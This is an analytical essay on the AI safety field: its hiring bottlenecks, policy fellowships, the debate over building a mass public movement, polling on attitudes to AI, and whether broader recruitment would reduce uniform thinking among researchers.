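Grantmaking is the smallest of these occupations. Between 30 and 60 people worldwide decide how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, and some of them say they miss good opportunities because they lack time. People disagree about how much experience the job takes. Career advisers often say people reach it after years in a field, but one former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving started there straight after graduate school. Critics complain that the people who fund policy work have rarely done any advocacy. A governance grantmaker, who had also started young and so had a stake in the answer, replied that advocates get so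 little feedback on what works that the experience teaches them less than outsiders think.

Kairos and Constellation estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while seven fellowships for other kinds of work will train only about 300. The gap between research and operations is certainly large, but they count two programmes that train people for AI policy as research fellowships, so policy is better supplied than their totals suggest. They also had a reason to stress the shortage, because they published the estimate to announce a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists.

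### Hundreds of applicants and an unfilled job

In 2026 a small team interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety, and seven people who lead organisations or match candidates with employers. The professionals averaged 15 years of work experience and came from technology, law, government, healthcare and other fields. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One employer had received 670 applications for a special projects post.

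Despite such numbers, jobs stay open for months. Kairos and Constellation say that a research job advertisement often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements.

Some interviewees blamed slow and cautious hiring. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two tests totalling eight hours. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than fill it with the wrong person. This is understandable in an organisation of ten people, but a vacancy also leaves work undone, which should matter a lot to anyone who expects human-level AI within a few years.

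Others thought employers were testing familiarity with the community. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice rewarded candidates for attending the right events, joining the right programmes and learning the vocabulary. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. If that attitude is common, employers are turning away the experience they told MATS they lacked.

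Employers say this is because many applicants lack "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety and of what the organisation is trying to do. 80,000 Hours defends this requirement for senior jobs, because a chief operating officer, for example, may have to write a budget that allows for rapid AI progress or decide which media outlets to work with. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on such questions.

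How long it takes to acquire context therefore matters. In an earlier set of interviews by the same team, several employers thought that a capable senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks. One had hired somebody with no AI safety experience who did so and made the organisation much more efficient. If that is typical, an employer who leaves a job open for six months to avoid a few weeks of training loses far more time than it saves. The employers disagreed, though, about whether weeks would be enough for research managers.

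Some applicants are also weaker than they look. Recruiters described applicants whose CVs matched the advertisement suspiciously well, probably with help from AI, but who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations records did badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Most of the professionals had come forward after reading the team's first article about the problem, and that article would attract people who were having trouble. The team also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking.

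### Would more publicity fill these jobs?

Publicity may already have brought in some of these applicants. Five people told the interviewers that public discussion of AI risk was reaching professionals well outside the existing community, and that cuts in government, charities and technology companies had left many of them looking for new work. Nobody has measured how much the publicity and the job cuts each contributed.

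In 80,000 Hours' survey of employers, about 20.8% of the best candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers came from its job board, which anyone can use. Employers also received more weak candidates from the board than in 2024, which 80,000 Hours described as "some quality dilution". Their median satisfaction stayed at eight out of ten, so they seem to have thought the good candidates were worth the time spent reading extra applications. However, people who use a job board are already looking for work, unlike most of a video's audience.

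An employer gains more from extra applicants when it has few good ones already. Suppose 670 people apply and 20 of them could do the job. A quick screen that passes 80% of the good applicants and 10% of the others leaves 81 people, 16 of them good. A publicity campaign then brings in another 670 applicants, of whom five are good. Another 71 people pass the screen, and the employer has to assess them all to find four more good applicants when it already had 16. But if none of the first 670 could do the job, the employer would need one of those four to fill it.

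Employers give conflicting accounts of which case is more common. One told the interviewers that at least 20 people in each round looked qualified from the start, while Kairos and Constellation put the number at zero to five. They may define "qualified" differently, since Kairos and Constellation require commitment and knowledge of AI safety as well as general competence.

More publicity would slow hiring further. Reading 670 applications for five minutes each takes 56 hours, and one person reported spending 30 seconds on each CV. Employers with too many applications to read have more reason to rely on personal recommendations, which many already use to fill these jobs and few outsiders can get. Employers would also still test applicants' familiarity with the field, though a regular podcast listener might at least pick up the vocabulary.

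Detailed outreach to mid-career people could do more to give them the context they lack. BlueDot offers a free 30-hour course for this purpose. 80,000 Hours thinks busy professionals need to learn about the field and make contacts in hours instead of weeks, and offers them advice calls. A ten-minute video can't teach that much, but it could direct people to a course or a call. Without such a next step and faster hiring, it would mostly lead to more rejections. Seven of the 18 professionals interviewed had come to feel unable to keep trying.

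### Who enters policy fellowships?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants in 2025, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). That is about one in 190, far more selective than MATS. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a record 74 fellows the same year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and people from its programmes went on to the US Senate, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither report breaks down how entrants first heard of AI safety, so we can't tell from these reports whether broad outreach brought them in.

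Fellows have arrived by very different routes. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes Fabio Garcia, a US Marine Corps pilot who had used AI agents to help the military set its requirements faster, and Severin Field, who surveyed AI experts about existential risk and had worked as an engineer at Intel before doing a MATS fellowship. Technical programmes can therefore supply policy staff too, though two people are too few to show how often this happens.

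Several programmes now look for people with more experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a fellowship that trains people part-time for three months and then places them in the US federal government. A faster version places people who already have government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. GovAI has opened a track for work other than traditional research, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* invites applicants with backgrounds in communications and policy.

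In Europe, Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements* announces a programme for people with at least ten years' experience. It puts the cost of a junior placement at €20,000 for six months and a senior one at €50,000 for a year, so a senior placement costs only a quarter more per year. That looks like good value if employers are right that they lack experienced people, but Talos says it has not yet tested whether senior fellows achieve more.

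Talos also told donors that it ranked second in the world as a source of AI policy talent, citing the 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders. The published summary supports a weaker claim, that Talos came second, after BlueDot, in a list of programmes that respondents recommended for gaining skills. One reader asked whether Talos fellows reduce the risk from AI more than the people employers would otherwise have hired, and pointed out that Talos had left this off its list of uncertainties.

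With 5,600 people competing for 29 places, AI policy doesn't seem to lack applicants, but it may lack applicants who have worked in government. Recruiting them through civil service networks or alumni groups would waste less time than another appeal to the general public.

### The argument for a mass movement

More policy staff won't help much if politicians don't want to act. Kairos and Constellation think governments and companies lack the political will and coordination to carry out all the good ideas that are ready to implement. If they are right, winning over voters may help more than hiring another analyst.

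Supporters of a mass movement argue that policies officials adopt quietly are easy for other officials to drop. According to Transformer, people working inside institutions helped bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and requirements for testing and transparency in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law, changes that few voters would have noticed.

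Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety can never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with organised groups of voters. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that supports the industry, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy expects Congress to legislate on AI anyway and thinks the groups that organise will shape what it passes. Companies also depend on customers, workers and investors, so public anger can affect them even without a new law. John Sherman, the former television producer, wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business".

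McCoy and Sherman would start with what already worries people, such as their jobs, their children and the data centre behind the school. McCoy sees these worries as symptoms of a deeper problem, that a few billionaires are gaining enormous power with nobody to restrain them. He thinks people who start with these worries can come to see loss of control over AI as part of the same problem.

### The argument against

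Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI policy, thinks a popular movement would stop focusing on existential risk. Calls for a ban on new data centres or a child safety law can draw a crowd, but those measures may do little to keep a very powerful system under control. He also thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. Officials might begin to associate careful researchers with protesters they regard as cranks.

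Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects allies from the wider anti-AI movement would bring mistaken beliefs with them. His example was how much water data centres use, the subject of the false claims Avisha NessAiver corrected on TikTok.

Transformer replies to Leicht that existential risk may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all, because it already ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll. This argument is good when applied to elections, but weaker when applied to persuading officials directly. ControlAI won over 112 British lawmakers by briefing them, without waiting for the public to rank extinction higher.

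Both supporters and critics of broad outreach worry about polarisation. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, which wants a mass movement to pause the most advanced AI, says the field must avoid a partisan split like the one over climate change "at all costs". Suppose 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans support a safety law, and a campaign raises this to 90% among Democrats but lowers it to 50% among Republicans. If the parties are the same size, 70% of their voters still support the law, but it could be less likely to pass because Republican politicians now have much less reason to vote for it.

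A movement also can't control everyone who joins it. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer argued that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate campaigning have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. That may be true in general, but this suspect had already found an organised group, and that didn't prevent the attack he is accused of.

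### What does the public already think?

In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans polled said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

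The concern crossed party lines, and few people thought either party was better at handling AI. That should encourage anyone who wants to build a broad coalition, but a clumsy campaign could waste much of this advantage.

People with very different worries can give the same answer to a poll. One truck driver in Minnesota, quoted with the poll, was most afraid that self-driving trucks would take his job. He and someone who expects AI to kill everyone could both answer "too fast", but they might want different laws. People could also rate human control as very important without having to rank it above their other worries. This helps to explain how eight in ten can care about control while existential risk finishes last in a list of concerns.

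Public support also depends on what a campaign demands. De Simone says a pause is broadly popular, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. A campaign for mandatory testing or a slower pace is much closer to most people's existing views than a campaign for a ban.

Since so many people already agree, outreach that only makes people more worried has limited room to help. It is harder to get them to contact a politician or change their vote. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office, also told Transformer that campaigners needed less to persuade the public than to tell people that they have a voice and can use it.

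### Has public attention moved policy?

The most relevant recent example for campaigners is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked its tactics, and the group declared that its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credits it with drawing much more attention to insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress and policy changed. Cathy Rogers, who works with Social Change Lab, calls this a positive effect of a movement's radical wing, but warns that violence can have the opposite effect and damage the reputation of everyone in the movement.

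It is hard to know how much of the change the protests caused. British gas prices rose sharply in the same months, which would have drawn attention to insulation anyway. Few people oppose warmer homes, while AI companies have strong reasons to oppose rules that slow them down. The case makes it plausible that an unpopular protest can help a cause, but it is weak evidence about whether the same would happen with AI.

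Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the anti-slavery campaign, which overcame powerful economic interests by pressuring lawmakers as public support grew. Campaigners founded their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades. That is too slow for someone who expects human-level AI by 2030, but a government can pass a law on testing much faster than it can dismantle an industry that much of its economy depends on.

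### Is support reason enough?

Public support could justify broad outreach even if no viewer became a researcher. A law requiring every company to test its models would protect people whether or not the campaign behind it recruited anyone. So would a company's decision to delay a dangerous product because its customers objected.

But a campaign for support, unlike a recruitment campaign, has to reach voters in both parties, including many who will never want to work on AI, and give them something specific to ask for. Its organisers should care more about calls to politicians, and what those politicians then do, than about watch time or fellowship applications. The makers of the *AI 2027* video had not decided what they wanted viewers to do, so its large audience is poor evidence of political support for anything in particular.

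A successful campaign would also worsen the shortage of policy staff. Politicians who suddenly hear from thousands of worried constituents will want a bill quickly, and somebody in the office has to know which agency could enforce it and what the tests should measure. If nobody does, public pressure is much more likely to produce bad law, as Leicht fears. A funder who pays for the campaign therefore has good reason to pay for the placements in government too, and to start them first, because training a policy adviser takes longer than releasing a video.

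## Does wider recruitment protect against everyone thinking alike?

Supporters of broad outreach hope it can keep researchers from all thinking alike. If most people in AI safety have read the same books, taken the same courses and applied to the same few funders, they are unlikely to notice when those sources are wrong about which risks matter or which research helps.

In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 experts, AI safety researcher Daniel Filan wondered whether many people were again overreacting to the latest breakthrough. When that was AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, many expected the first generally intelligent AI to resemble it. By the time of the interviews, they expected it to resemble a language model. Language models have improved so much since then that this expectation looks less likely to be a mistake. But if it is mistaken,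 a field that studies almost nothing except language models would be slow to discover the error.

### Is AI safety a monoculture?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have formed one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It describes a hypothetical student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the community's forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums. The same community recruits the student, produces the research and judges it. This is a plausible account of how beliefs spread, but it doesn't measure how much people agree.

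The money also comes from few places. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and that funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, argued that this leads researchers to crowd into a few topics. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained model produces its answers. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. However, researchers may also crowd into a topic because it is promising. Large employers can also change course, as Google DeepMind had just done by cutting back some of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

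*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the backgrounds of about 125 alignment researchers. Most were under 30, 84% were men, about 55% were politically progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative. Nearly all had found the survey through LessWrong, so it probably missed some of the field's variety. Men and women gave noticeably different answers to some basic questions, such as whether alignment research requires an engineering background, which suggests that a change in who enters the field could change which views are common in it.

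Respondents to a survey by the company AE Studio generally doubted that current research covers the range of plausible approaches well. Their doubt is striking because they were judging their own field, but AE Studio promotes neglected approaches and so had an interest in the answer.

In the 17 interviews, eight people called AI safety too insular, and four said its members don't think independently enough. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, thought "there's probably lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Yet the interviewer found more disagreement than expected. Seven people largely accepted the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like current language models, and four thought it would be quite different. The interviewer had chosen people partly for their range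 of opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available, so these numbers don't show how common each view is.

Leaders disagree a great deal about the size of the risk. In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their estimates of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. They agreed much more about priorities, with 43 of the 59 wanting more work on the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members that promoted this priority, and then reported agreement. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. That doesn't address the complaint about invitations, because people who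 might have disagreed but weren't invited weren't surveyed.

Some agreement among safety researchers is unavoidable, because someone who is sure the off switch will always work has little reason to join the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked experts whether we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the seven safety researchers averaged 1.29, so at least five chose 1. Academics averaged 2.93. The seven researchers' agreement on this question doesn't show that they would agree about what to do.

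### What the papers show

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and the misuse of personal data. It sorts the risks in the safety papers into 56 categories, from mislabelled training data to AI-assisted coups, which is a wide range for a field said to think alike. However, the sample leaves out blog posts, where much of the AI safety community's discussion takes place, and includes technical work by people who may have little to do with that community.

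The two fields' abstracts have also become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. This could mean safety researchers are taking up new subjects, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more similar.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seem more separate than their subjects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same field. Random pairing would have given about 50%. But the 83.1% fits the paper's other percentages only if it leaves out authors who had worked on both subjects. The divide between specialists is therefore real, but it doesn't include these authors, who made up 51% of those with at least two papers.

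How varied the field looks also depends on how it is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. Under that definition, the field includes much of AI ethics and is far from uniform. The narrower community that runs the fellowships and forums looks uniform in its backgrounds, funding and reading, but less so in its conclusions.

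### Three arguments for variety

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better if some of its members work on theories they think are probably wrong. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* quotes an example from Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). On the evidence, an old theory of burning has a probability of 0.51 and a new one 0.49, until an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch to the new theory at once, and nobody works on the old one even though it is almost as likely to be true.

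Suppose ten researchers must choose between approach A, which has a 60% chance of being sound, and approach B, which is sound if A isn't. Ten people have a 90% chance of making a sound approach work, and five people have a 75% chance. If all ten choose A, they succeed 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9). If they split evenly, one team is always on a sound approach, so they succeed 75% of the time.

Selfish researchers might split up anyway. If the successful team shares a prize equally, each of the ten people working on A can expect 5.4% of it. Someone who leaves to work on B alone, with a 30% chance of making it work if it is sound, can expect 12%. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) similarly describes how grants, prizes and prestige lead scientists to spread out without anyone planning it. But a new AI safety researcher can't work on B without first getting a grant or a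 job, and the people who award these may all prefer A.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, showed in 2010 how sharing results too quickly can make a group settle on a wrong answer. Suppose an old treatment cures half of patients and a new one cures 60%, though nobody knows this yet. Five clinics each try the new treatment on ten patients. If they pool their results and drop it when it cures fewer than half of the 50, there is about a 6% chance that bad luck makes them all drop it. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each clinic relies on its own ten patients, it has a 17% chance of dropping the treatment, but the chance that all five do is about one in 8,000. The clinics that continue can later convince the others.

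Something like this happened with stomach ulcers. In the middle of the twentieth century, researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause them. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize.

Independence also has a drawback. In this example, there is a 60% chance that at least one clinic gives up the better treatment for a while. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, an online glossary entry, quotes Zollman's view that variety should last long enough to stop people discarding theories too early, but not so long that they never agree. He found that either limiting communication or giving scientists strong initial opinions helps, but doing both keeps them divided for too long.

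The best-known argument for wider recruitment is a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers beats a group of the individually best ones, because the best tend to get stuck on the same solutions. For example, suppose four designs are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Two strong designers can each improve either of the first two to the third, but can't improve the third. A weaker designer can only turn the third into the fourth. Starting from a random design, each strong designer averages 3.25 points and the weaker one 2.75. Working together, the two strong designers still average 3.25, while one strong designer and the weaker one always reach 4.

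The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem proves very little. Its assumptions ensure that every individual sometimes gets stuck and that a varied enough group doesn't. The group of "best" people is effectively one person copied many times, because it comes from a large pool. The designer example has the same weakness, since its two strong designers use identical methods. In reality, able people differ from one another, so a group of them with different methods could beat a group chosen at random.

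### Do these assumptions fit a young field?

Kitcher's argument fits AI safety fairly well. The field is small, nobody knows which approach will work, and the hundredth person on a popular topic probably adds less than the second person on a neglected one. But the argument depends on researchers being able to list the promising approaches, and in a young field people may not have thought of some of the best ones yet.

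Zollman's argument fits the way AI safety researchers communicate. Many read the same forums and can share a result within hours, so an early disappointment could put everyone off an approach. But the scientists in his model get regular, reliable feedback from their experiments, while AI safety researchers can get such feedback only about present models, not about an AI that doesn't exist yet. Without that feedback, a community might keep a wrong belief for longer, but it might also keep useless disagreements going. If human-level AI is only a few years away, researchers have less time to settle those disagreements.

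Hong and Page's theorem fits AI safety worst, because it assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution, whereas John Wentworth and Thomas Kwa disagree about whether much of the field's output is progress at all. The theorem also assumes that everyone can improve some solutions, so it gives no reason to admit people who can't do research. It does give a reason to consider candidates' methods as well as their scores when choosing among those who can.

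### Does a wider audience bring in more ideas?

Adding people reduces shared error only if the new people make different mistakes. Suppose the errors of 1,100 researchers correlate at 0.3. The formula for correlated judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), then makes their average opinion only as reliable as that of 3.3 independent people. The field could instead recruit 100 outsiders who are equally accurate, and whose errors correlate at 0.3 with one another's but not at all with the insiders':

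| Who contributes | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|
| 1,100 insiders | 3.3 |
| 2,200 insiders | 3.3 |
| 1,100 insiders and 100 outsiders, with everyone's opinion counting equally | 3.9 |
| 1,100 insiders and 100 outsiders, with each group's average counting equally | 6.6 |

Doubling the number of similar people doesn't protect against everyone thinking alike. Adding a much smaller number of different people helps a little if the rest of the field outvotes them, and a lot if it listens to them.

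Broad outreach may still bring in people who think alike. Millions of people watched the *AI 2027* video, which tells one story about how AI might go wrong. They differ in age, job and country, but those who apply because of the video have all found the same argument persuasive. A student who came to the field after years of arguing with friends might have a less common view of it. A channel that presents several competing views would be less likely to have this problem.

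A narrow search can bring in more variety if it covers several disciplines. The Alignment Project's grants to economists and physicists added methods that most machine learning researchers don't learn. In the 2024 interviews, Gillian Hadfield, who studies how societies form rules, argued that safety researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists. She thinks people's behaviour produces and changes norms, whereas engineers often look for a fixed list. Inviting 20 social scientists could test the idea of a fixed list better than a video that brings in 200 programmers. More than 55% of the researchers whom Berg and colleagues surveyed agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, so the social scientists would have some support.

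Recruiters can find people from many disciplines at elite universities, and they can still end up with only programmers if they search less famous ones. Demographic variety is different from variety of opinion, though the two may be related. Transformer cites a poll in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. That is a good reason to wonder what a mostly male field is missing, but the poll doesn't show which research women would choose.

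### What happens after people apply

Selection can remove much of the variety that recruitment brings in. Suppose 20% of applicants have an unusual but well-informed view and are half as likely as the others to get through each of three stages, such as a fellowship's screening, a mentor's choice and a job interview. They would make up 3% of those hired. If outreach doubled their share of applicants to 40%, they would make up 8%. Removing the bias from two of the three stages would raise their share of those hired to 11% without any more outreach.

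Nobody has measured such a bias, but it could come from scoring applicants on how they rank AI risks, as MATS has done, or from preferring people the selector already knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers but can just message someone he knows.

People who do get in may hide their disagreements. Researchers in the AE Studio survey wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence within five years, and that their colleagues saw safety research and making AI more capable as incompatible. A newcomer with the same mistaken impression might keep quiet about an opinion that most colleagues share. Publishing anonymous surveys of researchers' views would be a cheap way to correct such impressions without recruiting anyone.

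### Choosing mentors for variety

MATS tries to preserve variety by accepting some mentors whom its advisers rate lower than others. Ryan Kidd says MATS makes several of these "diversity picks" each round, then uses feedback and fellows' results to decide which mentors to choose next time.

This could matter more than the variety of applicants, because mentors choose their own fellows. If every mentor wants fast experimenters, wider publicity mostly gives them more fast experimenters to choose from. A mentor who prefers fellows who sit and think will choose different people from the same applications. Kidd believes that MATS now trains more people who come up with new lines of research than before, partly because of how it chooses mentors, although such people make up a smaller share of fellows.

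This means MATS passes over some mentors with higher ratings. If advisers rate unfamiliar approaches too harshly, MATS loses less than the ratings suggest. But the same advisers help decide which unusual mentors are good enough, so an approach that the whole field wrongly dismisses may still get no place. Using fellows' results to choose the next mentors could also favour topics that produce papers quickly. MATS hasn't published a list of its diversity picks or shown whether their fellows stayed with unusual topics after the programme.

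Funders could do something similar by reserving part of their budget for approaches that few people are working on. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) used a model to find that a mix of "mavericks" and "followers" is ideal in many areas of research, because mavericks also make followers more productive. By that argument, a fellowship doesn't need every mentor to be unusual.

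### When agreement is useful

People who share assumptions can work faster. They don't have to define their terms or argue about whether the problem exists before starting an experiment, and they can trust one another's judgement about what to try next. Newcomers who reject the basic argument would take up their time, which is scarce if powerful AI is close. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* acknowledges that what keeps scientists working on different theories can also stop them agreeing quickly on a successful one.

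Members of a group can learn from one another and still keep some variety in their ideas. In simulations for *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own sometimes did better than groups whose members always copied the best one available. The members who chose at random didn't all adopt the same solution at once.

People also sometimes disagree only because they understand a word differently. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports on polls that a research group ran in 2026. Readers were most divided over the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Some who agreed seem to have meant that the community gives it too little attention for its moral importance, while some who disagreed seem to have meant that the community gives it more attention than most people would. Both can be true,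 so defining "neglects" might remove much of the dispute. Recruiting more people on each side would make the poll look more varied without adding an idea.

### How to measure the range of ideas

The number of recruits from new places doesn't show whether the field thinks differently, so a better measure would start with what researchers work on. Someone could sort each year's papers and forum posts into the risk categories that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used and calculate the effective number of topics, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Ten equally popular topics count as ten. If one topic takes 60% of the work and the other nine share the rest equally, they count as 2.6. Comparing this number for people who arrived by different routes would show whether any route leads researchers to a wider spread of topics.

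To find out whether training narrows people's views, fellowships could survey fellows anonymously, using the same questions on the first day, on the last day and two years later. They should compare the spread of answers as well as the average. If estimates of extinction risk range from 2% to 80% at the start and from 30% to 50% at the end, the fellows have converged, perhaps because they learned something or because they copied one another. Applicants who narrowly missed a place should answer the same questions, since news about AI could change everyone's views over the same period.

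The most direct test is whether people recruited through different routes make different mistakes. Researchers could forecast the results of, say, 100 safety experiments before anyone runs them. If the errors of people recruited through videos correlate as strongly with the errors of student-group recruits as with each other's, recruiting through videos hasn't added this kind of variety. If economists' errors correlate much less with everyone else's, and the economists are about as accurate, including their forecasts will make the field's average more reliable.
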